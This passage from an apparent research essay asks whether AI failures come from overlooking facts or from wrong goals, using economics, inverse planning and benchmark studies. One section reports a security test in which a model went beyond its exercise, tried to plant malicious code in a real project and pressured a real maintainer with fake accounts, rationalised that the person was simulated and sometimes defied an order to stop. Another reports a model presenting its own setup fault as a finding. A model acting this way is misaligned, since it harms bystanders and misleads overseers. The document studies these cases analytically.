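Each of these explanations is about as short as a description of the behaviour itself, and no explanation can be much shorter than that. A realistic explanation is longer because it also has to specify how strong each of the agent's biases is. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't even rule out the opposite goal, since reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the explanation's length. An observer who relies on simplicity therefore can't distinguish an agent that wants safe dinners and overlooks old notes from one that wants its colleagues to fall ill and is extremely bad at making that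 happen.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. But their main point seems right. People judge each other's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people want and how they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and an observer of an AI system needs some too.

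### Revealed attention

Economists traditionally infer that a shopper who buys *x* when *y* is available prefers *x*. This is wrong if the shopper never saw *y*. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume instead that people choose the best of the options they notice, and that taking away an unnoticed option doesn't change what they notice. If S is the set of available options and Γ(S) is the part of it that the person notices, then

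if x is not in Γ(S), Γ(S without x) = Γ(S)

This is true of someone who reads only the first page of search results and of someone who works out in advance which options are worth inspecting.

Suppose an assistant picks restaurant *a* when *a*, *b* and *c* are available, but picks *b* when *c* is closed. Closing *c* changed the choice, so it must have changed what the assistant noticed, which means the assistant had noticed *c*. It chose *a* anyway, so it prefers *a* to *c*. Its preference between *a* and *b* is still unknown. It may prefer *b* but have overlooked it while *c* was open, or it may prefer *a* but have overlooked it once *c* closed.

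One more choice might settle this. If the assistant picks *c* when only *a* and *c* are available, then removing *b* changed its choice too, so it had noticed *b* and prefers *a* to *b*. It would then like *a* best, even though it chose *a* from neither pair. This could happen if *a* is hard to find and the assistant searches thoroughly only when it has to decide between *b* and *c*.

The method can overturn what looks like a clear preference. This example is adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, with groceries in place of their letters. A shopper likes tea best, then pasta, then rice, then crackers, but looks only at the first aisle, which has room for two products. The shop puts crackers and rice there whenever it has them, never puts pasta there with crackers, and adds tea only if there is space left.

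| In stock | First aisle | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|
| Crackers, rice, pasta, tea | Crackers, rice | Rice |
| Rice, pasta, tea | Rice, pasta | Pasta |
| Pasta, tea | Pasta, tea | Tea |
| Crackers, pasta | Crackers | Crackers |

An observer can infer that she prefers pasta to crackers, even though she never buys pasta when there are crackers. When the crackers sold out, she switched from rice to pasta, so she had noticed the crackers and prefers rice to them. When the rice sold out, her choice changed again, so she had noticed the rice too and prefers pasta to it.

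The method reveals nothing about what an agent notices if its choices are perfectly consistent. Such an agent might consider every option or only the one it picks. The assumption about unnoticed options can also fail. An agent that skims long lists but reads short ones carefully may notice more after someone removes an entry it hadn't read. Finally, the theory is about overlooked options, whereas the dinner agent overlooked a fact about an option. An observer could add and remove calendar notes instead of restaurants, but would then need a similar assumption about notes.

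Choices that vary from one occasion to the next can reveal more. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, suppose that an agent notices each option with a fixed probability *q* and then takes the best one it has noticed, or nothing if it has noticed none:

chance of choosing a = q(a) × product of (1 − q(b)) for every available b that is better than a

Suppose an assistant prefers the grill but notices it only 30% of the time, and notices a noodle bar 90% of the time. It books the grill 30% of the time and the noodle bar 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of the time, so booking counts alone would mislead an observer about its preference. If the noodle bar closes, the grill's share stays at 30%, but if the grill closes, the noodle bar's share rises to 90%. Only a preferred option can take bookings from another, so the observer can infer that the assistant prefers the grill.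 With enough choices of this kind, an observer can work out the full preference order and the probability *q* of noticing each option.

This depends heavily on the assumption that *q* doesn't change with the other options available. Manzini and Mariotti show that if *q* can change without restriction, their model fits every possible pattern of choices. The assumption is doubtful for a language model, because its attention weights must add up to 1, so the weight on one piece of text depends on the rest.

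### Learning the wrong values from someone who missed something

AI systems that learn what people want from what they do can also confuse not noticing something with not caring about it. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the pedestrian has noticed the lane might conclude that he wants a bicycle to hit him.

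In inverse reinforcement learning, a learner watches someone act and infers the reward that would make the actions sensible. The standard method assumes that the person plans with an accurate picture of the situation:

P(reward | path) ∝ P(path | reward) × P(reward)

Rane and colleagues add the person's construal, the simplified picture that the person actually plans with, and infer both together:

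P(reward, construal | path) ∝ P(path | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

They tested the two methods on mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. The mazes contained blocks of nine squares, and some blocks had a lighter square, or notch, that people could walk through. Four simulated people each went through three mazes. Two of them preferred pink and two preferred yellow, and one of each pair didn't realise that the notches were passable.

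The difficult case was the person who preferred pink but didn't understand notches. In two mazes the pink goal could be reached only through a notch, so this person went to yellow twice and pink once. The standard method confidently inferred a preference for yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% identified the preference correctly, and in each of the others 98% or 99% did. Across the four cases, their answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's. Four cases are too few for the correlations to mean much, but 70% is clearly better than guessing.

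The researchers built notches into the joint method as the one feature that someone might overlook. They also told the participants that notches can be hard to see, and that everyone goes to their preferred goal if they think they can get there. Neither the method nor the participants therefore had to discover what the walker might have missed. What they were given are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said an observer needs. The experiment shows how useful these assumptions are, but not where a learner would get them in a world with thousands of features.

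Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much worse a learner can do by ignoring construals:

gap in performance ≤ γ × R / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

Here γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward, and the mismatch measures how far the person's picture of what each action does is from the truth. Under this formula, small misunderstandings may matter more when later rewards count for more. But the formula is of little use for the mazes, where a missed notch raises the mismatch to 2, its largest value. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 180 × R, although no two ways of acting can differ by more than 20 × R.

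The opposite problem is to infer what someone overlooks when their goal is known. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* did this with 1,000 simulated drivers who differed in how much they tended to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The method recovered the tendencies for ice and cones quite well, but did worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a large penalty that most drivers took the cars into account whatever their bias, so the bias rarely affected what they did. A tendency to overlook something may therefore be hardest to measure when overlooking it would do the most damage.

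The same study tried to explain a driver who ignored ice as one who liked driving on it. Even with the best-fitting bonus for ice, the driver who liked ice was much more erratic than the one who ignored it, and mainly used one of two patches that the other had used about equally. An observer can therefore sometimes tell an oversight from a wrong goal, as long as they are willing to assume that the driver doesn't plan in some strange way.

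### Changing the display and the stakes

With an AI system, an observer can also run experiments. Four tests seem useful: making the feature conspicuous, raising the stakes, asking about the feature separately, and looking inside the network. They don't come from a single paper, but each has precedents.

The first two are meant to change *p* and *w* one at a time. Say the nut restaurant again has a convenience of 9 and the safe grill 7, so the agent books the grill only if w × p is more than 2. All four agents below use a *p* of 0.2 when the allergy note is at the top of the request. The numbers in the table are w × p.

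| Agent | Note in an old calendar entry | Note at the top of the request | Old entry, stakes tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares (w = 100) but never sees old entries (p = 0) | 0: nut restaurant | 20: grill | 0: nut restaurant |
| Cares (w = 100) but barely registers old entries (p = 0.01) | 1: nut restaurant | 20: grill | 3: grill |
| Sees the note (p = 0.2) but cares only slightly (w = 5) | 1: nut restaurant | 1: nut restaurant | 3: grill |
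| Sees the note (p = 0.2) and doesn't care (w = 0) | 0: nut restaurant | 0: nut restaurant | 0: nut restaurant |

Making the note conspicuous separates the first two agents, which have a salience failure, from the last two, which have a goal failure. Raising the stakes doesn't do this by itself, because one agent of each kind responds and the other doesn't. It is more useful as a second step, after an agent has ignored even a conspicuous note, because it can show whether the agent cares slightly or not at all.

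*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports that making a fact more conspicuous can correct a model's errors. Small language models read a text that said, for example, that KEY1 was "apple", followed by filler, then that KEY2 was "banana", followed by more filler. They then had to say what KEY1 was. With 1,024 tokens of filler, one model got none of 400 questions right. Repeating the correct entry at intervals closer to the question raised its score to 399. The task is artificial, but it is hard to see what goal could explain the original errors.

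With a real assistant, the main problem is that making a fact conspicuous also hints that the user cares about it. If someone moves the allergy to the top of the request, an agent that doesn't care about allergies but wants to please the user may book the grill, and its indifference would look like a salience failure. To reduce the problem, an experimenter could shuffle all the notes, tell the agent that their order is random, and compare the bookings when the allergy happens to come first with those when it comes last. A conspicuous note might also fail to change the booking even though the agent cares about the allergy, because the agent doesn't know the restaurant's sauces contain nuts.

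Raising the stakes has the opposite problem, because it can affect what the agent notices. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean found that people in simple experiments adjusted their attention in response to incentives. An agent that searches the calendar more carefully when more is at stake might find a note it would otherwise have missed.

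Raising the stakes without changing the display is also difficult. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models on 1,249 scenarios, many of which changed one aspect of the risk while keeping the task as similar as possible. In one, a user asks an agent to schedule a shutdown of a computer that is running either a video editor or a monitor in an intensive care unit. The second version has higher stakes but also more striking wording. A general change, such as a higher penalty for any failed booking, would raise the stakes without altering the allergy note.

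When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the cases in which a model had acted safely became unsafe. Some models may have acted just as they had before, since an action that is safe under review can be dangerous without it. If so, they didn't respond to the higher stakes, which could mean either that they overlooked the risk or that they didn't care about it. The researchers therefore also scored whether the models' written reasoning recognised the risk. Models that did so acted safely more often, but not always.

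### Asking the agent

An observer can also ask the agent, in a separate conversation with the same calendar, whether any guest has an allergy. If it can't answer, it probably can't find or understand the note. If it can, it could have found the note while booking, but may still not have noticed it.

*GrandGuard* (2026), a study of how chatbots treat elderly users, measures a "knowledge-action gap":

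gap = share of prompts the model labels unsafe when asked − share of its own responses that are safe

Many of the models it tested could recognise risks that they didn't act on. This rules out simple ignorance, but not indifference.

The question in this test can itself make the model notice something it had overlooked. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which object in a picture a task was about. The classifiers worked when text before the picture stated the task, but did no better than chance when there was no text or the text only described the objects. A question about allergies might similarly change how a model represents the calendar, so a correct answer is weak evidence about what the model represented when it made the booking.

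Asking a model afterwards why it chose a restaurant avoids this problem, but it works only if the model reports accurately. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's internal activity and asked it where the disturbance was. A classifier could find the location from the model's activity even when the model's answer was wrong.

### Looking inside the network

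Examining an agent's internal workings can settle questions that its behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she matches his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, anyone who could read it would see whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour, and whether she matches the bet when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But the observer would have to know what the program's variables stand for, and a neural network's variables have no labels.

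Researchers often use a "probe", a small classifier trained to detect a particular fact from a network's activity. In the experiment with KEY1 and KEY2, Karim and colleagues looked at questions where a model had chosen the wrong word. With 256 tokens of filler, a probe found the right word 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing, so the model often had the answer but didn't use it.

But probes can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may detect something that merely tends to accompany the fact, and that a very flexible probe can succeed by fitting noise. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) guards against fitting noise by training the same probe on shuffled labels, which should make it fail.

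Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers have to change the information to find out whether it affects the choice. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) did this with pairs of recordings in which the same speaker said the same words with different emotions. The researchers replaced part of the model's activity for one recording with the matching part from the other, and checked whether the answer changed more than it did after a random replacement.

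Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* to study a driving model that takes a view of the road as input, writes out its reasoning and then plans a path. They considered three possible causes of a crash: the model doesn't represent the obstacle, it can't produce a safe path, or it represents the obstacle but the plan hardly responds to it.

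In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle ahead, 58.1% of a driving model's planned paths hit it. A probe could distinguish these scenes almost perfectly from identical ones without the obstacle (it scored 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Yet in every scene with the obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, the model planned at least some paths that hit it. It often braked, but too late. In tests on recorded drives, removing the car's recent speed from the input changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras. Swapping the written reasoning changed the planned motion even less than blanking the cameras.

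The researchers then added a penalty for paths that entered the obstacle, without retraining the model. When the penalty used the obstacle's exact position, the share of such paths fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. When the position came from the model's internal activity, the share at new locations fell from 65.0% to 11.7%. The model could therefore produce safer paths, and it already contained most of the information needed to do so.

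This is probably a salience failure, since the car's past speed determined a decision that should have depended on the obstacle. But an agent that noticed the obstacle and didn't care about it would also have the information and not use it. The penalty's success doesn't show which failure occurred, because a penalty for hitting things gives the agent a reason to avoid the obstacle as well as information about it. A better test would strengthen the model's own representation of the obstacle without adding a penalty. If the car then stopped in time, its goal was probably sound. The same test could work for the dinner agent, and since the text of the request wouldn't change, the agent would get no hint about what the user wanted.

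## Do current AI systems miss what matters, or get caught by what does not?

AI systems make both kinds of error. An irrelevant detail can change a model's answer to a problem it can otherwise solve, and a model can leave out something important that is in its input. Newer models seem to make fewer of these errors on short puzzles, but they still make them on longer, less well-defined tasks.

Most studies of these errors measured whether a model got the right answer, not why it went wrong. Few included tests like those that distinguish failing to notice something from not caring about it, so some of their findings are much easier to classify than others.

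### Arithmetic with a spare sentence

A simple way to test for distraction is to add something irrelevant to a problem a model can already solve. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the language models of the time solved far fewer of them. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added sentences to math problems that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Adding such sentences lowered accuracy by up to 65%, depending on the model.

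These were salience failures, because the models could do the arithmetic and it is hard to think of a goal that would have made them prefer 185. The likely cause is that nearly every number in a school problem is needed for the answer. A model that learned from such problems would tend to use every number it saw, which works well until a problem includes an irrelevant one.

Reasoning for longer does not always help a model. In 2025, Aryo Gema and colleagues gave models very easy counting questions with irrelevant details and varied how long the models reasoned. One question described an apple and an orange, gave the probability that they were particular varieties, and asked how many fruits there were. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned for longer. OpenAI's reasoning models mostly ignored the irrelevant details, but were more easily misled when a simple question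 resembled a famous puzzle.

In another of their tasks, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With longer reasoning, some models gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to things like sleep. Showing the models a few worked examples largely corrected this. Perhaps longer reasoning gives a model more chances to mention an irrelevant detail, which then becomes part of the text it is working from.

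### Alice's brother

Alice has four brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is his sister too.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, gave language models several versions of this puzzle that differed only in the numbers, none of which was above seven. GPT-4 tried each of four versions 60 times. It got one version wrong almost every time and another right almost every time. Luck can't explain this, because a model with a 50% chance of success on every version would usually score between about 37% and 63% over 60 attempts. The pattern was similar when the researchers changed the instructions, for example by asking the model to think carefully.

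They also tried three easier questions about the same family, asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original puzzle and requires the model to count Alice. Models solved all three whatever the numbers were. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models could carry out the basic steps but failed to recognise that every version had the same structure.

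The puzzle doesn't clearly separate a failure to notice from a lack of skill. The particular numbers affected whether the model used the right method, even though they don't matter to the method, so this could be a salience failure. But the original puzzle is harder than the easier questions because only it requires the model to count Alice among her brother's sisters. A model with a shaky grasp of that step might succeed only with numbers that resembled something in its training.

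The researchers wrote a longer version with cousins, uncles and aunts as distractors and more relationships to work out. Errors on it could also have either cause.

Reasoning models such as o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did better on average, but their scores still varied a lot when the numbers in the puzzle changed. All three date from 2024 or early 2025, and models that now prove research-level theorems are unlikely to have much trouble with the Alice puzzle. But a high score on a published puzzle is weak evidence that a model has become better at noticing things. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs that some models had seen older versions of the puzzle in training. When they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on puzzles of this kind, it went from failing them to doing well.

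### Moral details in the noise

Omissions are harder to test for than distractions, because the experimenter has to decide what a good answer would have mentioned. In 2025, Daniel Kilov and colleagues ran such a test on moral problems. They compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on several skills, including identifying the morally relevant features of a case and saying how much each one matters.

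The first experiment used short stories of a kind common in ethics research, in which almost every detail matters morally. The models generally did better than the ordinary people. The second experiment used new stories that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, and this time several of the models did significantly worse than the people.

This is good evidence that a model can reason well about moral considerations when someone has already picked them out, but still miss them in an ordinary description. That matters a lot for assistants, because a calendar or an inbox contains far more irrelevant detail than a philosopher's example. The comparison's main weakness is that the two sets of stories differed in content as well as in the amount of irrelevant detail. A cleaner experiment would use the same stories with and without those details.

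### Directions to the library

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the frame problem itself. The prompt told the model that it was a city guide and listed ten things happening in the city, including children playing in a square, a broken-down car, mimosa blooming in a park, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, and late trains. The model had to say which information affected a user's route to the library and which it could ignore, and then suggest a route.

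The prompt then added that the path near the café was closed and that the user wanted to take a train to a museum after the library. This is the best part of the design because it changes what is relevant. The late trains, which didn't affect the walk to the library, now affect the trip to the museum.

Oka gave the prompt to 13 models or model versions, five times each, and scored the answers out of 60 on six criteria, such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the update. Several commercial models consistently scored highly. The open models varied much more, but they were all very small (under 4 billion parameters), so their results show little about open models in general.

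Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to deal with the frame problem. The high scores do show that a model can sort a short list into relevant and irrelevant items, the kind of sorting Dennett's third robot was still attempting when the bomb went off, and can revise the list when plans change.

But the prompt removes the hardest part of the task, much as the question about Dracula did for R3CON. It reduces a whole city to ten facts and includes an explicit question about which of them matter.

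The prompt also doesn't say where the library is relative to anything else, so there is no correct route to compare the answers with. Yet one of the six criteria is how well the model optimises the route. An answer that sounds sensible could therefore score well.

This would be a much better test of noticing if the experimenter put the same ten facts into a long, ordinary conversation, included a map, and had the user ask only for directions. The experimenter could then check whether the model steers the user away from the building that is about to collapse.

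### Picking out the key finding

Real work is closer to that kind of test, since nobody lists the relevant facts in advance. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI's staff judged the results by the standards they apply to employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that required judgment. Fable 5.1's work on one basic kind of chart was good enough most of the time, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it.

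Two of the failures concern what matters:

- **The missing answers.** GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer at all. GPT-6 Astra reported this as a key finding about what the models could do, when it was a fault in its own setup.
- **The crowded chart.** Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's clean, simple style, but it produced a cluttered graph with too much information in it. A human designer given the same task made a simple chart.

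The missing answers look like a salience failure. GPT-6 Astra noticed a striking number but apparently didn't connect it with the limit it had set itself, and almost any experienced researcher would check the setup first. But it might have considered the limit and wrongly ruled it out, which would be a mistake in reasoning. Giving the model its own results and asking for possible causes would help test this. If it named the limit at once, it probably just hadn't thought of it before. The cause of the crowded chart is even less clear, because Fable 5.1 may have treated too many facts as important, or it may have judged them correctly and been bad at design.

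A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two in the title, still fell short of the employee standard. In research tasks, models struggled to pick out the key findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. So models with similar benchmark scores can differ a lot in open-ended work. The average also covers design, writing and other skills, any of which could explain the gap, so it doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is better at noticing what matters.

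### A real person in a security test

The hardest case to interpret is a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In the exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

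In the most serious run, the AI system tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated parts of the exercise, so the most charitable explanation is that it made a factual mistake and would have stopped if it had known the people were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident.

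In long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary to avoid running out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet, or asked it about the situation.

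After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue with the task, it kept attacking. Even with all 16 additions, it did so in every run. They then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. (With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.)

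Six of the seven models in this experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

### Oversight, indifference or a convenient belief?

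A simple lack of knowledge can't explain these results, since Mythos 5 gave the right answer when asked. There are at least three other explanations.

**The model didn't think about the harm while it was working.** Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that led to an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. In the rest, the model apparently never considered it. Asking about the harm would have made the model consider it, which could explain why the answers were so much better than the conduct. On this explanation, the attack was a salience failure. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what affects its behavior.

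**The model gave the harm too little weight.** The added facts made the relevant information more prominent to Mythos 5, roughly as moving the allergy note does for the dinner agent. The attack rate didn't change, which points to a goal failure. The effect of the explicit order also fits this explanation, because a model that follows instructions but puts little weight on harm to strangers would ignore facts about the victim and mostly obey an order to stop. But the order could also have worked by drawing attention to something the model had overlooked. And the added facts were in a long summary, where they were less prominent than they would have been at the top of the request.

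Järviniemi and colleagues favour the explanation that **the model reached whatever belief let it carry on**. They call this "motivated reasoning". They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In one, a model concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants. Plenty of human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way.

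Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the maintainer was real, so a model arguing that the maintainer was real had good evidence available and less need for bad arguments. Two other results strengthen their case. Mythos 5 used invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to be the cause. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, though the evidence for this hadn't improved.

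Motivated reasoning is hard to classify as either a salience failure or a goal failure. In the dinner agent's score, c − w × p, the weight on harm (*w*) and the estimated chance of harm (*p*) are separate numbers. In a motivated reasoner, the wish to finish the task lowers *p*, so a fault in the goal produces a fault in what the agent takes into account. Correcting only the belief might not work for long, because the same wish could produce another convenient belief.

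An ordinary oversight seems the least likely explanation for the runs with all 16 additions. Choosing between the other two explanations is much harder, and different runs may have had different causes. Järviniemi and colleagues think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect because they lacked information about how the model was trained.

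### What the newer models did

To see how common this conduct was, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave when it didn't go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for not going through with it |
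|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

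Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect records, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult, so it might not stop if the attack were easier.

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. This may mean that they care more about harm or are better at noticing it, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have believed that nobody could get hurt.

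### Which failures are which

The clearest examples of salience failures come mostly from short puzzles and older models. This doesn't show that newer models have fewer such failures. A puzzle has a known answer and is unlikely to involve a conflicting goal, so an error is easy to classify. In a long research task or a security exercise, the same oversight could be mistaken for poor reasoning or indifference.

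| Finding | Most likely kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Models subtract the small kiwis, or lose count because of irrelevant details | Salience failure | Little doubt, since the same models solve the problems without the extra details |
| Models miss moral features among irrelevant details | Probably a salience failure | The same stories without the irrelevant details |
| Scores on Alice's family depend on the numbers | Undecided between salience and skill | A reminder that Alice is also a sister, with every set of numbers |
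| The smallest models do worse on Oka's prompt | Probably a limit of skill | Questions about each of the ten facts separately |
| GPT-6 Astra reports its own setup fault as a finding | Undecided, though it looks like salience | Asking it to list possible causes of the missing answers |
| Fable 5.1 makes a crowded chart | Undecided between salience and skill | Asking it to rank the facts before it draws anything |
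| Mythos 5 attacks a person it can identify as real | Undecided, but probably not a plain oversight | Strengthening its internal representation of the harm without giving it any new instruction |

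## Is what an AI system notices a separate thing to align?

Salience is a separate alignment target only if developers could get an AI system's goals and abilities right and still find that it overlooks things that matter. Three conditions would have to hold. They don't come from a single paper, but they follow fairly directly from what "separate" means:

1. What the system notices can vary while its goal stays fixed.
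2. Different training pressures shape the two, so training that corrects the goal doesn't also correct what the system notices.
3. Bad salience needs a different remedy from a bad goal.

Arithmetic would meet all three criteria. A model can get worse at arithmetic without its goals changing, and practice at arithmetic fixes the problem. But nobody calls arithmetic an alignment target, because developers train it anyway and mistakes are easy to spot. So to count as a separate alignment target, salience must be able to go wrong even when the model's abilities and goals are intact.

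The first condition is the easiest to meet. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, imagines a man who has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow shoelaces on their date. He takes promises seriously, but after a long day at work he doesn't notice the colour of his laces. When she reminds him, he changes them at once. His commitment was the same before and after the reminder. Experiments also support this, since people keep looking at a colour that used to signal a bigger prize even after they know the prize has changed.

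Most of the disagreement is about the second condition. Much of the training that shapes an agent's goals also shapes what it notices, and if the overlap were complete, nobody would need a separate remedy.

### Is noticing just a skill?

One objection is that salience is only a kind of capability. An agent that wants a safe dinner and overlooks a nut allergy has failed by its own standards, so it has a reason to do better. If it is capable enough, it will know that it tends to miss things, and it will search more widely, keep checklists and ask the guests. Developers also have a commercial reason to fix such failures, since few people would pay for an assistant that overlooks serious risks. On this view, salience failures should become rarer as systems improve. Newer models do seem to make fewer of them on short puzzles.

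The philosopher Onora O'Neill takes a similar view of people, which Vaccarino Bremner (2022) describes in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*. O'Neill accepts that someone who hasn't noticed bullying can't consider whether to stop it. But she treats noticing as a preliminary step, because the person still has to decide what to do. Vaccarino Bremner replies that noticing and deciding are harder to separate, because someone who sees "bullying" instead of "teasing" has already mostly decided to step in.

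*Attending Well in the Attention Economy* offers another reason to think that good attention follows from what an agent needs. It describes the function of attention as organising a person's mental resources to meet their needs in context. This may be right, but attention can still fail at that function, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

The main reply to the capability objection is that training corrects only the oversights that lower the reward. Suppose that one booking in 100 involves an allergy that only the calendar mentions. A bad booking loses the assistant 10 points if the scoring program detects the problem, and checking the calendar takes time, which costs 0.05 points. If the program detects a share *f* of the bad bookings, the average benefit of checking during training is

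0.01 × f × 10 − 0.05

If the program detects all of them, checking the calendar gains 0.05 points per booking, so training will encourage it. If the program detects only a fifth, checking loses 0.03 points per booking, so training will teach the assistant to skip the calendar, even though the guests would still be better off if it checked.

A gap like this could also spoil the assistant's goal, but it doesn't have to. Suppose many other training requests state the allergy, and the program always penalises a booking that ignores it. The assistant can learn from these requests to give allergies their full weight. An agent can learn how much a fact matters from cases where the fact is in view, but to learn to look for the fact, it needs cases where the fact is out of view and something penalises missing it. Those cases are probably rarer and harder to score, because whoever writes the scoring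 program has to know about the fact too. This seems the best reason to think that salience meets the second condition.

A capable agent with the right goal could sometimes find its own blind spots, but an oversight often leaves no trace, while an arithmetic mistake is more likely to cause a visible inconsistency. For example, if a guest goes home ill and nobody tells the assistant, its records still list the booking as a success.

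The capability objection is probably right about oversights that make a system visibly worse at its job, because developers will find and correct those whether or not they think about salience. It is much weaker when an oversight harms people who don't score the work. Better rewards might fix those oversights too, but developers would have to design the rewards around what the system fails to look at, so they would still largely be working on salience.

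### Heylighen's argument against the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent system that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Heylighen argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, and his reasons are about relevance:

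1. No agent can evaluate every possible course of action. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible versions.
2. An agent therefore has to pick out a few promising steps before it evaluates anything.
3. Whatever does the picking is a kind of value. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is both rejecting it as bad and predicting that it is poisonous. Values work as "relevance filters".
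4. An intelligence without values would have no filter, so it would face the frame problem.
5. Language models avoid the frame problem by continuing text in plausible ways. They learned what is plausible from human authors, who mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable. The filter therefore carries human values with it.
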